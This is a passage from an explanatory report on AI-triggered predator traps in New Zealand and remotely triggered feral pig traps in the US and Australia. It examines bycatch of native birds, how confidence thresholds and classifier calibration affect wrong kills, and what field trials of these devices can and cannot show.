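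More importantly, the traps differ in what they do after a match. The Multi-trap fires, while the AutoTraps models only become armed, and the animal then apparently has to put its head in to set them off. A bird could still be killed if a possum armed the trap and wandered off, and the bird put its head in before the trap disarmed. The lock for kea and weka should prevent this if the camera recognises the bird in time.

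Predator Free Te Kinga is trying to remove all possums from 3,700 hectares of a wet West Coast mountain. It considers the AT520-AI good value at NZ$1,030 because otherwise staff have to fly in by helicopter and walk for five hours to a trap that may have caught something months ago. The new traps can go six months without a service. On one night, a single trap killed two rats four hours apart.

### Envico's Spitfire

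Like the Felixer, the Spitfire sprays poison onto an animal's fur. It identifies its targets by physical traits such as length and weight, without a camera. The stoat version is a tunnel with sensors that respond to anything that conducts electricity. According to Lincoln Ecology's *The spitfire* (2022), these sensors can distinguish the long body of a stoat from the small, compact body of a rifleman, a tiny forest bird. The possum version is mounted on a tree and uses a minimum weight and a daytime lock to exclude kea.

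Researchers from Lincoln University, the Department of Conservation and other organisations tested 65 devices of an early stoat model in the Blue Mountains of Otago for about six weeks in 2013. *A new toxin delivery device for stoats* (2018) describes the trial, which used camera traps to measure how the chance of detecting a stoat changed. Lincoln Ecology reports that the stoat population fell by 62%. Cameras trained on the devices recorded no other species receiving the poison. Many of the devices broke down before the trial ended because of faults in their weatherproofing and circuits. The research team included Connovation, the company that built the Spitfires of that period, so the trial was only partly independent.

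Envico Technologies took over the design in 2019 and rebuilt it. The 2013 results may not apply to the new model, which has different hardware and will use different poisons. The Department of Conservation has stopped work on the stoat Spitfire with its original poison, PAPP, and is funding a version with 1080 gel, along with another poison mixture for possums and rats. The expected price was $200 in 2022, but a later target was under $400.

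New Zealand's environmental regulator has to approve the version for each species separately. Envico also has customers in French Polynesia and Texas, according to Predator Free NZ's *The Spitfire*. The Texan devices spray medicine onto opossums, which shows that recognising an animal and killing it are separate functions and that people choose what to load.

### The Cacophony Project's camera and trap

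The Cacophony Project started with a thermal camera, sold as the DOC AI Cam, that identifies predators and alerts the user but cannot kill. A Lincoln University study found thermal cameras 3.5 times as sensitive as ordinary trail cameras. DOC's comparison chart of AI devices lists the AT520-AI and Critter Solutions' trap as "kill enabled", but not the DOC AI Cam.

The Cacophony Project's *High Interaction Rate Trap* describes a live-capture trap with a much larger opening than usual, which the developers designed after watching tens of thousands of videos of predators ignoring traps. When an animal walks in, blinds drop around it. The trap can reset itself for up to four catches. The developers claim that over ten times as many animals interact with it as with other live-capture traps.

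The Cacophony Project designed its first digital trigger to catch everything. *First crack at a digital trigger* says false alarms, such as a moth flying too close to the camera, are acceptable because the trap can reset. That is reasonable for a trap that takes animals alive but would be a bad rule for one that kills them, and the developers changed their approach as they moved towards an automatic kill.

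The Cacophony Project's *Predator Free 2050 Ltd fund further development of our trap* describes the stages of the trap's development. In the first, the thermal camera enables the trap only when it recognises a predator, so other animals can walk through. The next planned version catches the animal, sends a notification and waits for a person to confirm the species before letting the animal into a kill cage. The developers are also working on a mechanism that kills without confirmation and clears the body.

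The middle version would have a human in the loop, but the developers treat it as a step toward automatic killing. They want automatic killing because it would end the daily visits that live-capture traps require.

Recognition could also let a trap catch predators in a set order, a use unrelated to protecting birds. The trap could catch stoats and cats first, then possums, and leave rats until last, because the smell of rats attracts the other predators. The program would then deliberately spare animals that it is eventually supposed to kill.

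| Device | What it checks | What a match does | A person's part in each kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT220 | Whether it is dark | Any animal can set it off at night | None |
| AT220-AI, AT520-AI | Camera images, normally to 80% | Arms the trap | None |
| Multi-trap | Images and other sensors, usually to 95% three times, then position | Fires the trap | None |
| Spitfire | Size, shape or weight | Sprays poison | None |
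| High Interaction Rate Trap with AI camera | Thermal images | Allows the trap to close | Deals with the live animal, or confirms the species in the planned version |
| DOC AI Cam alone | Thermal images | Sends an alert | Decides whether and how to act |

### Networks that report a catch

Many "smart" traps in New Zealand are ordinary traps with a magnetic or vibration sensor that reports when they go off but cannot distinguish a stoat from a robin. The reports travel over networks such as Celium, a long-range system from Encounter Solutions, and LoRaWAN, a low-power radio standard for sending small amounts of data over long distances.

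LiveCapture, which runs on Celium, lets staff disable cage traps by radio. Staff can control when the traps work, but not which animals enter them.

The AT520-AI has a classifier and a network connection, but staff receive its reports only after it has killed. Philip Green, a field adviser at Southern Lakes Sanctuary, gets a daily summary with pictures of the animals that visited. He can also fire a trap remotely, and he plans to use this to catch cats. Cats learn to associate the sound of a possum trap with a free meal, so he would fire an empty trap to draw the cat to a baited cage next to it.

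Network problems at Te Kinga show why developers put the decision inside the trap. The signal is not always best where predators go, and staff sometimes have to move a trap 20 metres to get a connection. Lightning has destroyed one relay. A trap that needed a person to approve every kill over the network would stop working whenever the connection failed, whereas one with an onboard classifier should only report late.

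### How many native birds do ordinary traps kill?

Conventional traps provide a baseline for judging AI-triggered ones. *400-plus weka killed, DoC justifies trapping methods amid concerns* (Lyth, 2025) uses records from an app for conservation staff and community trappers. Between 2020 and 2024, more than 65,000 traps killed 431 weka, 219 robins, 12 tīeke (saddlebacks), eight kea, eight kākāriki (parakeets) and one tuatara, a lizard-like reptile. They also caught about 364,500 predators, more than three-quarters of them rats.

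That is about one native animal from this list for every 540 predators. By this measure, about 99.8% of catches were predators, a higher precision than the Felixers' 96.4% in the Australian desert, even though the traps don't identify animals. This is probably mainly because rats are abundant and cats are scarce. The records may also be incomplete, since the Kea Conservation Trust acknowledges that some trappers are reluctant to report a dead bird.

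A classifier therefore has little room to improve the national average, but it could matter a great deal in particular places and for particular species. Weka have long, flexible necks and can reach the trap without fully entering the box. The department requires longer boxes or side entrances where weka live, but it concedes that these do not always protect chicks and small adults. Robins can enter any box that admits a rat, but a camera might be able to tell the two apart.

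The department defends its traps by saying they save far more birds than they kill. This is plausible for robins, which rats and stoats often kill on the nest. But a trap that killed as many rats and spared the robins would be better still, so this defence is not enough to decide which trap to use.

### Kākā and kea

Kea Conservation Trust's *Ground-based pest control in kea habitat* (2022) records that the basic AT220 has killed kākā in Dunedin and Wellington. The trust inferred that kea were probably at risk too and advised against using the trap in kea habitat unless it was absolutely necessary to protect another threatened species. The guide doesn't give the number of deaths or trap nights, so it can't be used to calculate how often the trap kills kākā.

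Brook Waimārama Sanctuary's *Trapping and kākā* (2026) still lists the AT220, the version without a camera, as a higher risk to kākā, which now range beyond the sanctuary's land in Nelson. It tells trappers to run the device only at night, install the latest firmware, avoid fruit lures and mount it at least 1.35 metres up, with no perch below. They also have to make sure enough daylight reaches the light sensor, so the daytime lock, like the Felixer's sensors, depends on how well a person has chosen the site.

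Kea are an even harder test because they take traps apart. They remove screws, roll boxes over and poke sticks through the entrance to set off the trap. By 2022, the trust knew of at least 24 kea deaths in DOC 150 and 200 series traps. Paul Kavanagh, who directs Southern Lakes Sanctuary, says his team originally tried AI because they had no kea-safe possum trap.

The team put disarmed AT220-AI traps in front of captive kea at Kiwi Park in Queenstown. The birds played with them enthusiastically. In more than 2,000 images, the program never mistook a kea for a target, and Haydn Steel of NZ AutoTraps says it scored every image from the kea enclosures at zero percent as a target. The Department of Conservation approved the smart traps for use in kea habitat in December 2024.

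These results come from the trap's user and its maker. They are encouraging, especially the zero scores, which suggest that the kea were far below the 80% threshold. But the 2,000 images are not all independent tests, because a few birds playing in front of a camera can produce hundreds of similar pictures.

The department's kea specialists had warned about this kind of evidence three months before the approval. In *Guidelines for assessing “Kea Safe” pest contol tools* (2024), the Kea Recovery Group does not generally endorse safety trials on a single captive population and strongly prefers that they be paired with tests on wild birds. One dominant male may keep five others away from a new object, and captive kea can be unusually eager or bored. Wild kea also learn from one another. At some sites, they learned to reach the bait in traps that had stood for years without trouble, and a series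 of deaths followed.

The Te Kinga project ran a trial in the wild, leaving unarmed traps out for a year and monitoring them with trail cameras. No kea touched the traps, which suggests a low risk to kea at that site. The trial did not test whether the classifier could recognise kea, because none visited the traps.

Neither trial shows what kea might do to the equipment over several years. The recovery group reports that kea open camera housings, snip cable ties and pull out wiring, and an AI trap has a camera, cables, an aerial and a solar panel. A trap that stays locked until it recognises a predator should be harmless if a kea breaks the camera. Damage to the locking mechanism would be more serious, and tests using pictures of kea cannot show whether the birds would cause it.

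### Weka on Waiheke

The Multi-traps on Waiheke spent several months in photo-only mode, recording the local wildlife. Frank Lepera, who manages the stoat operation, says they never identified a non-target, such as a weka, as a target. Lepera is a user of the traps, and he gives no count of weka or of passes by the traps. Still, unlike the test on captive kea, the trial tested the program on free-living birds where the traps would operate.

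Earlier assurances about the same technology were premature. The Kea Conservation Trust's 2022 guide said that Critter Solutions' algorithm could "completely exclude native birds", but also that trials with non-target animals had not yet been done. In the same list, its entry for the Cacophony trap said that no AI could yet tell introduced mammals from native birds. The person who updated the guide worked for the environmental consultancy Boffa Miskell, as did Blackie, who led the Critter Solutions project. The guide names Blackie's employer, but readers would have to know who employed the updater to see the connection.

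Independent testing has concentrated on how well traps kill. Landcare Research's *Pen testing the kill efficacy of nine predator traps*, for example, includes tests of the AT220 on feral cats. These tests can show whether a trap kills an animal already in it, but not whether a classifier would have allowed it to fire on the right animal.

It is also not yet known whether the open design catches the stoats on Waiheke that refuse to enter boxes. Lepera has found the results encouraging so far, but he says his team already has tools that catch stoats and needs one that can catch the last of them.

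## How often do species classifiers err, and what does a confidence threshold trade away?

A device that picks its own targets can fire at a non-target or let a target walk past. A stricter setting spares more non-targets but lets more targets go. The counts from the desert Felixer trial by Pedler and colleagues show how often each mistake happened.

| What passed | Device fired | Device did not fire | Total |
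|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or fox | 293 | 855 | 1,148 |
| Anything else | 11 | 16,266 | 16,277 |
| Total | 304 | 17,121 | 17,425 |

The second row gives the target specificity of 99.93%, and the first column gives the precision of 96.4%, which falls as targets become rarer.

### What rarity does to precision

About 14 non-targets passed for every cat or fox in that trial. Suppose that 1,000 pass for every cat, and that the device makes mistakes at the same rates as before. It fires at 25.5% of cats, so each cat brings 0.255 correct firings on average. It fires at about one non-target in 1,480, so the 1,000 non-targets bring 0.676 wrong firings. Precision is then

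0.255 ÷ (0.255 + 0.676) = 27%.

Nearly three in four firings would be wrong, although specificity would still be 99.93%. The device would fire at a much smaller share of non-targets than of cats, but there would be 1,000 non-targets for every cat. To restore precision to 96.4%, the device would have to cut its wrong firings to about one in 100,000 non-target passes.

Something similar happened when the team moved Felixers into a fenced reserve to remove intruding cats. The devices recorded 1,901 passes, only seven of them by a cat, and fired twice, once at the cat and once at a bilby. Two firings are weak evidence, but the error rates from the whole trial, applied to these passes, give a similar result of about 1.8 correct firings and 1.3 wrong ones.

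Low precision matters much less when a person checks the output than when a device acts on it automatically. Downey's *Don't discard that pangolin* imagines a camera trap that records 200 unwanted videos for every video of a pangolin. Software can often discard 80% of the unwanted videos while losing only 10% to 20% of the wanted ones. That leaves 44 to 50 unwanted videos for each pangolin video kept, which saves an ecologist a lot of viewing. A lethal trap that fired on the same output would be wrong about 98% of the time.

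When precision falls, the device kills fewer cats but makes the same number of wrong firings per 1,000 non-target passes, so it does not shoot more bilbies. A precision of 50% might be acceptable in a reserve where one cat could kill dozens of bilbies. To judge this, one must know how much each outcome matters as well as how often it happens.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the animal in front of the device is a target. Let *B* be the benefit of killing a target and *L* the loss from killing a non-target, both compared with not firing. The expected value of firing is then

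*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Firing is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when

*p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *B*).

If a wrong kill is as bad as a right kill is good, the device should fire whenever its confidence is above 50%. A threshold of 80%, the default on the AT520-AI, makes sense if a wrong kill is four times as bad as a right kill is good. A threshold of 95%, the usual setting on the Multi-trap, makes sense if it is 19 times as bad, and 99% if it is 99 times as bad.

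The figure of 19 can be seen in animals that score exactly 95%. If the score is a true probability, 19 out of 20 of them are targets, so a user who doesn't fire at this group spares one non-target for every 19 targets missed. Anyone who sets the threshold at 95% is therefore implicitly treating one wrong kill as equal to 19 missed targets.

Lower thresholds make sense when mistakes do little harm. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes software that emails an alert when a camera photographs a chosen species, with a default threshold of 50%. If the alert is false, someone has glanced at a picture unnecessarily. One Kenyan project uses the software's elephant alerts to open a water valve automatically, and a mistake there presumably wastes some water. The same default would be reckless on a kill trap, where a mistake can kill an animal of another species.

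Neither *L* nor *B* is fixed. If a cat is likely to come back tomorrow, missing it tonight only delays the kill, so *B* is small and the threshold should be high. If the animal may be the last stoat on an island and rarely comes near a trap, *B* is very large and a lower threshold may be right.

*L* depends on which non-target species the device might kill. A single threshold uses the same *L* for a kea and a common songbird, whereas a complete rule would weight the probability of each species by the loss from killing it. The AT520-AI's special lock for kea and weka is a rough version of such a rule.

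Some classification errors don't lead to killing the wrong animal. The Cacophony Project's *How accurate is Artificial Intelligence for predator recognition?* points out that a trigger can safely mistake a hedgehog for a rodent, because both are pests in New Zealand. An accuracy figure that counts this as an error understates how well the program would work as a trigger. Bycatch depends on how often the program puts a protected animal in any of the target groups.

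### When is a score a probability?

The threshold rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score can be treated as one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning its scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier scores 100 images at 0.8, about 80 of its identifications should be correct.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration of camera-trap classifiers, meaning how closely their confidence scores match how often they are right. They trained five types of model on about 369,000 images of European animals and tested them on new images from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal. They then grouped the test images by score, calculated the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.

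On the Portuguese images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 2.4 percentage points for the best model to 34.3 for the worst, MobileNetV3. The researchers included MobileNetV3 because it is light enough to run inside a camera. Traps also need light models, because their chips have to run on very little power. Dussert and colleagues did not test the programs in New Zealand's traps, but their results are a good reason not to assume that identifications a trap makes with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

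The models' confidence scores were generally higher than their actual success rates, which changes the trade-off without the user noticing. If only 80% of the animals that score 95% are targets, a user who sets the threshold at 95% because they consider a wrong kill 19 times as bad as a missed target is in effect treating it as only four times as bad.

Classifiers can also be underconfident. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports an average gap of 17 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for its classifier of African forest animals, mostly because the classifier was right more often than its scores suggested. A trap with this fault would let some targets go even though it had identified them correctly. The paper advises against reading the scores as probabilities and recommends recalibrating them before setting any threshold for automatic alarms.

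One common remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into scores. A constant above one makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme without changing which species it ranks first. Using one constant per model across all three test areas, Dussert and colleagues reduced calibration error by an average of 38%. Someone has to label a set of test images to find the constant.

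A classifier can also lose its calibration after the device goes into the field. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) warns that this can happen when conditions no longer resemble those in training. A fall in the number of targets is enough to cause it, even if every animal looks the same as before.

Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on pictures, half of stoats and half of birds. A stoat score of 95% then means that such a picture is 19 times as likely to come from a stoat as from a bird. If stoats make only one in 100 visits to the trap and birds make the rest, the odds that a picture with that score shows a stoat fall to 19 to 99, or about 16%. A trap that fired at that score would be wrong about five times out of six. To keep the true probability at 95%, the user would have to raise the threshold to about 99.95%.

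As a trapping campaign succeeds and stoats become rare, their scarcity is a reason to raise the threshold, while the growing value of killing each remaining stoat is a reason to lower it. A user who leaves the setting at 95% throughout the campaign accounts for neither change.

### Do three confirmations make a trap 400 times safer?

The Multi-trap fires only after its program has recognised a target three separate times. Suppose the program mistakes 5% of the pictures of a certain bird for a target. If each picture were an independent test, the chance of three mistakes in three pictures would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for a single picture.

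The starting figure of 5% is an assumption. If the scores are calibrated, a 95% threshold limits the share of accepted pictures that are wrong. It does not determine the share of bird pictures the program will accept, which should be far below 5% for most birds.

The assumption that errors are independent is even less realistic, because successive pictures of one bird are so similar. At the AT520-AI's speed of about a twentieth of a second per image, three pictures could cover less than a fifth of a second, and a feeding bird may hardly move in that time. If the first picture has a 5% chance of error, and each mistake raises the chance of another on the next picture to 80%, the chance of three mistakes in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about one in 31.

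The risk also grows with the number of pictures. A bird that stays to eat the lure may appear in 60. Even if the errors are independent, the chance of at least three among 60 pictures is about 58%. If the three errors have to come in a row, the chance falls to about 0.7%. The safety of the rule therefore depends heavily on whether the count resets after a picture that does not match, and Predator Free NZ's description of the trap does not include this detail.

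Dussert and colleagues found that all five models were more accurate on a whole sequence of images than on single images, by up to ten percentage points for MobileNetV3. Combining the images by taking the highest score in the sequence made the models overconfident, while averaging the scores made them underconfident. Averaging the raw outputs before converting them into scores worked best overall.

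The Cacophony Project claims a larger gain for its thermal camera, from 60–70% accuracy on individual videos to nearly 100% on a whole visit by a common predator. These are the developer's own figures, but its explanation is convincing. Over several videos, an animal comes closer and moves out from behind obstacles, so the camera gets a clearer view of it. A trap could do the same by spacing out its three confirmations, but the stoat might leave before the third.

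### What zero mistakes can prove

A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, that rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

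The desert Felixers never fired during 273 passes by people, but under this rule, that excludes only error rates above about 1.1%. For the 52 passes by dingoes, which also triggered no firing, the limit is nearly 6%. The top sensor is a better reason to expect the device not to fire at a walking adult. It would not protect a crawling child, though, and data on passing adults cannot show how the device would respond to such a child.

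The classifier made no mistakes on more than 2,000 images in the captive kea test, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.15% for its error rate. But this assumes 2,000 independent trials, and repeated pictures of the same birds are not independent.

Suppose there were ten kea, and the program either recognised a given bird in every picture or missed it in every picture. The test would then be equivalent to ten trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 26%. The true rate is probably well below that, because kea look much alike and each bird appeared in many positions. Still, a 2,001st picture of the same bird adds very little evidence compared with a picture of a new bird at a new site.

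*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tested a classifier of British wildlife that was 88.8% accurate on new images, and estimated the uncertainty in that figure by recalculating it many times from random selections of the data. Drawing whole sequences of images at random gave a 95% confidence interval of 88.0–89.5%. Drawing all of each contributor's images together gave an interval of 86.9–91.0%, which is nearly three times as wide and roughly what one would expect from a test with about one-seventh as much independent data.

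Reports of kea trials should likewise give the number of birds and sites alongside the number of images. A tester needs about 600 independent passes without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 0.5% for one species, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%, but few threatened animals will walk past a trap that often.

### Why classifiers do worse at new sites

A trap has to work in places its developers have never photographed. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which introduces a model for British mammals, warns that classifiers tend to learn features of the cameras as much as those of the animals, and that accuracy routinely falls when they are first used at a new site. If most of the stoats in the training pictures stand in front of the same tree fern, a classifier may partly learn to recognise the fern.

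The drop in accuracy varies widely. In an extreme case, *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports that a model trained on African images was 84.77% accurate on similar images but only 16.17% accurate on American ones. A sensible manufacturer would retrain the model before moving a trap to another continent, so evidence from shorter moves is more useful.

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a general model that can classify over 800,000 species, at 546 cameras. They made the task easier by limiting the model's choices to species known to occur at each camera. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was still only 50–80% at 162 others. Jeon and colleagues say that no one has solved how to predict which sites will have high accuracy, so a trap owner cannot yet know how well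 the model will work at a site without testing it there.

Better design and regional training can reduce the problem. Fergus compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which had been used to train the best model, a regional one. That model was 90.1% accurate. On cropped images of animals from its original sources, its classifier had scored 0.991 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false identifications. Much of the apparent fall comes from a harder test, because the complete system has to find each animal before naming it, and it scored only 0.916 even on the original sources.

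The other three models were right in 53% to 56% of images, but their mistakes would affect a trap differently. Two of them found no animal at all in about a quarter of the images, so a trap using them would often have failed to fire. SpeciesNet, a global classifier, found nearly all the animals but named a species in only 57% of images, and gave a broader label such as "mammal" in most of the rest. When it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time. A trap that fired only when SpeciesNet named a target species would therefore miss many targets, but it would make far fewer wrong kills than the model's 53% overall accuracy suggests.

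Even for the best model, many of the most frequent errors involved similar-looking animals in infrared night images, such as spotted hyenas mistaken for jackals. Manaaki Whenua's *Using artificial intelligence to monitor wildlife* describes a New Zealand tool that detects about 98% of wallabies but a much smaller share of mice. It too has difficulty at night, and generally does worse with black-and-white night pictures than with daytime colour ones. Possums are active at night, so a possum trap often has to identify animals from these harder pictures.

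A sound classifier can score well on familiar recordings and still report many false detections on new ones. Ghobakhlou, Barzegartabrizi and Lai (2026), in *Cross-Model Confusion Mapping*, trained small neural networks to recognise possum calls. The highest F1 score on familiar recordings, 99.03%, came from a network whose training set included randomly chosen examples of other sounds. The five networks trained on that set each reported between 660 and 901 possum calls in an hour of night-time forest sound with no possums in it.

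To fix this, the researchers played possum calls to BirdNET, a program that recognises birds but not possums, and noted which birds it mistook them for. They added recordings of four of those birds to the training data. Their preferred network then raised no false alarms in the forest recording, but it found only five of the 16 possum calls in two other recordings. Another network trained with the same birds found 11 of the 16 and raised five false alarms.

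Ghobakhlou and colleagues preferred the cautious network because false alarms waste field time. That is a judgement about *L* and *B*, and a team searching for the last possum in a valley could judge differently, since missing one animal could be worse than making five wasted trips. If the alarm released a kill bar, the cautious network would be the obvious choice. But its perfect score probably overstates how well it would do on new recordings, because the researchers picked it from about 30 networks after seeing how each did on these ones. AUT's *Teaching Ai to recognise possum calls* (2026) reports that the researchers have not yet studied how it performs around the ruru, New Zealand's native owl.

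### The test at Motupohue

The most relevant field test of a kill trap's classifier comes from a user, a trapper named David, who described it in *Assessing AI in Conservation*, a post on the forum of the pest-control platform Trap.NZ. He classified 2,500 images himself, about five days' worth from 80 AT520-AI traps at Motupohue, and his answers matched the program's 67% of the time.

That figure combines several kinds of disagreement, many of them harmless, so it does not measure the share of birds the traps spared. Most of the errors with possums, for instance, involved one already dead under the kill bar. In other cases, the program classified a predator as a bird or as nothing, so the trap missed a chance to kill it.

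The serious errors were birds, nearly always waxeyes (small songbirds), that the program classed as rodents. David writes that each of these errors would have killed a bird. Some of the waxeyes may have been safe, because a trap should arm only at a score of 80% or above and he doesn't give the scores for these images. He also doesn't say how many birds were actually killed. Another user asks whether the 3 or the 10 in David's table is the number of images with both a bird and a rodent. If those are the counts for the two ways of confusing birds with rodents, the dangerous error affected at most ten of the 2,500 images.

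Even a small error rate matters at Motupohue because it has few predators and many waxeyes that feed inside the traps. David suspects that the program would do better where predators are still common. Its overall accuracy and precision would probably be higher there, but each waxeye that came to feed would be in the same danger as at Motupohue.

The result also differs from the perfect score on captive kea, although both tests used AI traps from the same manufacturer. A large parrot looks much less like a rat than a waxeye does, especially to a program that, as David notes, cannot judge size. The kea test therefore provides little evidence about small birds.

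Retraining the program on local pictures can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues list results for 20 cameras where they repeatedly retrained the model on all the pictures collected so far and tested it on those that came next. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% without retraining to 53.2% with it. Some species had barely appeared in the earlier pictures, and the vegetation and the mix of animals had changed by the time of the test. Retraining that altered fewer of the model's parameters and compensated for rare species raised the average to 82.2%.

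A trap therefore needs another period in photo-only mode after retraining. David plans a similar check at Motupohue, repeating his comparison every time the manufacturer releases a new model.

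## How do people confirm the catch from afar in feral pig traps?

In many modern feral pig traps, a camera sends pictures over the mobile network to a person, who may be many kilometres away. That person identifies the animals and sends the command to close the gate. The pigs stay alive in the pen until someone arrives to shoot them. Because a person approves both the capture and the kill, these traps keep a human in the loop.

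Trappers use this arrangement mainly so they can spring the trap when every pig in the group is inside, and partly to protect other animals.

### Why trappers want the whole sounder

A sounder is a family group of one or more sows and their young, often from several litters. Trappers traditionally catch sounders in corral traps, which are pens of steel mesh panels baited with corn. When a feeding pig pushes against a wire or stick, the gate shuts, often while other pigs are still outside. *Assessing whole-sounder removal versus traditional control* (Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues, 2023) explains that the pigs left outside keep breeding and can become trap-shy, which makes them harder to catch.

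Stephen Ditchkoff, a wildlife scientist at Auburn University, told Field & Stream (2015) that his team killed all but two of the pigs on a 20,000-acre (about 8,100-hectare) study area at Fort Benning, Georgia. Within two years, 70 to 100 pigs lived there. Some had probably moved in from outside, since two pigs would have had to breed extremely fast to produce that many. Still, the rebound explains why Ditchkoff judges a campaign by the number of pigs it leaves behind.

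Trapping the whole group may also delay the arrival of new pigs. Sounders tend to stay within their own home ranges, so neighbouring sounders may take some time to move into a vacant range.

### One capture, from corn to rifle

In *Shifting to sounders*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2022) describe removing sounders from 27 square kilometres of public hunting land in Alabama. They first put out corn and cameras to find the pigs, and told sounders apart by coat markings, sex, age and group composition. This gave them a list of the pigs that had to be inside the trap before the gate closed.

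They then built a pen from five panels, each 4.9 metres long, with a drop gate from the American company Jager Pro. The gate stayed open while the pigs got used to feeding in the pen. Australia's national procedure for trapping feral pigs, PestSmart's *NATSOP-PIG001 National Standard Operating Procedure* (2024), allows one to two weeks for this and recommends a camera to check that the whole group is going in.

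The team monitored each ready trap remotely from 5 p.m. to 6 a.m. When the entire sounder was inside, an observer closed the gate from a distance, drove to the trap and killed the pigs.

The BoarBuster, another commercial trap, is a round steel pen, 5.5 metres across, that hangs from three poles above the corn until an observer drops it over the pigs. The pigs can walk in from any side instead of through a gate.

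A person watching either trap has to check that all the pigs are inside and that nothing else is, because corn also attracts other animals. If the watcher overlooks a deer, the person who comes to shoot the pigs can still release it at the site, as PestSmart's procedure requires for unharmed non-target animals. But the procedure also has instructions for animals badly injured by a falling gate. A hanging steel pen could presumably injure a dog or a child, so the watcher has to look for them before sending the command.

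People have time to make this decision because the pigs stay to eat. A Felixer, by contrast, has to fire while a cat walks past. If a trapper is asleep or has doubts about a picture, the gate stays open and the sounder will probably return for more corn another night.

The pigs then wait for the shooter. In a German study, *Stress Assessment of Wild Boar (Sus scrofa) in Corral-Style Traps*, a person off site closed the gate while watching live video, and the team caught 138 wild boar in 27 captures. The boar died an average of 1 hour 32 minutes after capture, and the longest wait was 2 hours 17 minutes. That is probably shorter than the wait in many traps without a phone link. Under PestSmart's procedure, trappers set the gate in the evening and check it the next day, so a pig caught at 9 p.m. may spend the night in the pen.

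### How much better are remotely triggered traps?

*Effectiveness and Efficiency of Corral Traps, Drop Nets and Suspended Traps* (Gaskamp, Gee and colleagues, 2021) compared three designs on ranches in southern Oklahoma between 2010 and 2012. The corral traps had trip wires. The drop nets hung over the bait until a person nearby released them by remote control. The suspended trap was a square steel pen that sent an alert to the trapper's phone when a webcam detected movement. The trapper could then watch live video and drop the pen from anywhere.

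| | Corral trap | Drop net | Suspended trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A pig | A person at the site | A person by phone |
| Pigs caught in total | 60 | 296 | 245 |
| Average catch | 3.9 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Share of estimated population removed | 48.5% | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Person-hours per pig | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| Price of one trap, 2011 | $500 | $3,500 | $1,500, plus $50 a month for data |

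The traps that people triggered caught more than twice as many pigs at a time. The suspended trap probably also saved labour. Gaskamp and colleagues didn't record how long trappers spent looking at their phones, which they call minimal, but that time would have to average nearly 14 hours per capture to cancel the saving over the corral trap.

The capture rates are less certain. The team caught 60 pigs in corral traps, but the 48.5% figure counts only 27 of them, from two ranches. The team also used the suspended traps in a different year from the other two designs. Two of the researchers, Gaskamp and Gee, hold patents on animal traps, and Farm Show's *"Drop Trap" Catches Entire Wild Hog Herds* links Gaskamp and the foundation he worked for to the BoarBuster.

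The trial also can't show how much of the difference came from having a person decide when to close the trap, because the trap designs differed too. The human-triggered drop nets and suspended traps had no walls at ground level, and pigs regularly walked under them within a day. The corral traps had walls and narrow gates, and pigs hesitated to enter them even after a week of free corn.

Kilgo and colleagues ran a stronger trial at the Savannah River Site, a large federal property in South Carolina. They randomly assigned ten areas of 20 to 36 square kilometres to one of two methods. In five areas, forest service staff used Jager Pro and BoarBuster traps to catch whole sounders, and shot any pig that would not enter. In the other five, contractors used box and corral traps that pigs triggered themselves, and hunted with dogs.

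After one year, pig density had fallen by an average of 53% in the whole-sounder areas and 33% in the traditional ones, but the 33% decline was not statistically significant. By the end of the second year, the two groups had similar densities, at 1.87 and 2.11 pigs per square kilometre. The whole-sounder crews worked about a third as many hours in the second year as in the first.

Pigs also came back quickly, because sows gave birth and other pigs moved in. In the first year, whole-sounder crews in the median area removed 40% more pigs than were estimated to be there at the start, but density fell by only about half. The earlier trial in Alabama did better. Lewis and colleagues removed their last known sounder in December 2017 and saw no others in the next seven months, but a river bordered much of their land and they worked there for about two and a half years.

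The South Carolina paper reports that the traditional method took less labour, with 1.82 pigs removed per person-hour against 0.69 for whole-sounder trapping. By its totals, however, the two methods took about the same labour per pig. Whole-sounder crews removed 976 pigs in 1,038 hours (0.94 per hour), and the contractors removed 472 in 540 hours (0.87 per hour). The published rates are probably averages of separate areas or years.

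The whole-sounder crews also drove less, about 8 kilometres per pig compared with 40 for the contractors. They could see on their phones when a trap was empty, whereas the contractors had to visit every trap daily.

This trial doesn't isolate the effect of the human trigger either. The whole-sounder crews put out corn for one to two weeks before trapping, while the contractors did no pre-baiting, and this difference may explain part of the result. *Spatial behavior of socially isolated wild pigs (Sus scrofa) following sounder removal* describes a similar wait with ordinary trip wires. Researchers set the wire only once the entire sounder reliably entered the pen. They placed it at the back of the trap, 40 to 50 centimetres above the ground, high enough for small pigs and many other animals to pass under.

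### Can a trap take the whole group without a watcher?

The best evidence that traps don't need a human trigger comes from passive net traps. These are rings of netting that pigs push under to reach the bait and then cannot easily leave. They have no gate, so the first pig to enter doesn't shut out the others.

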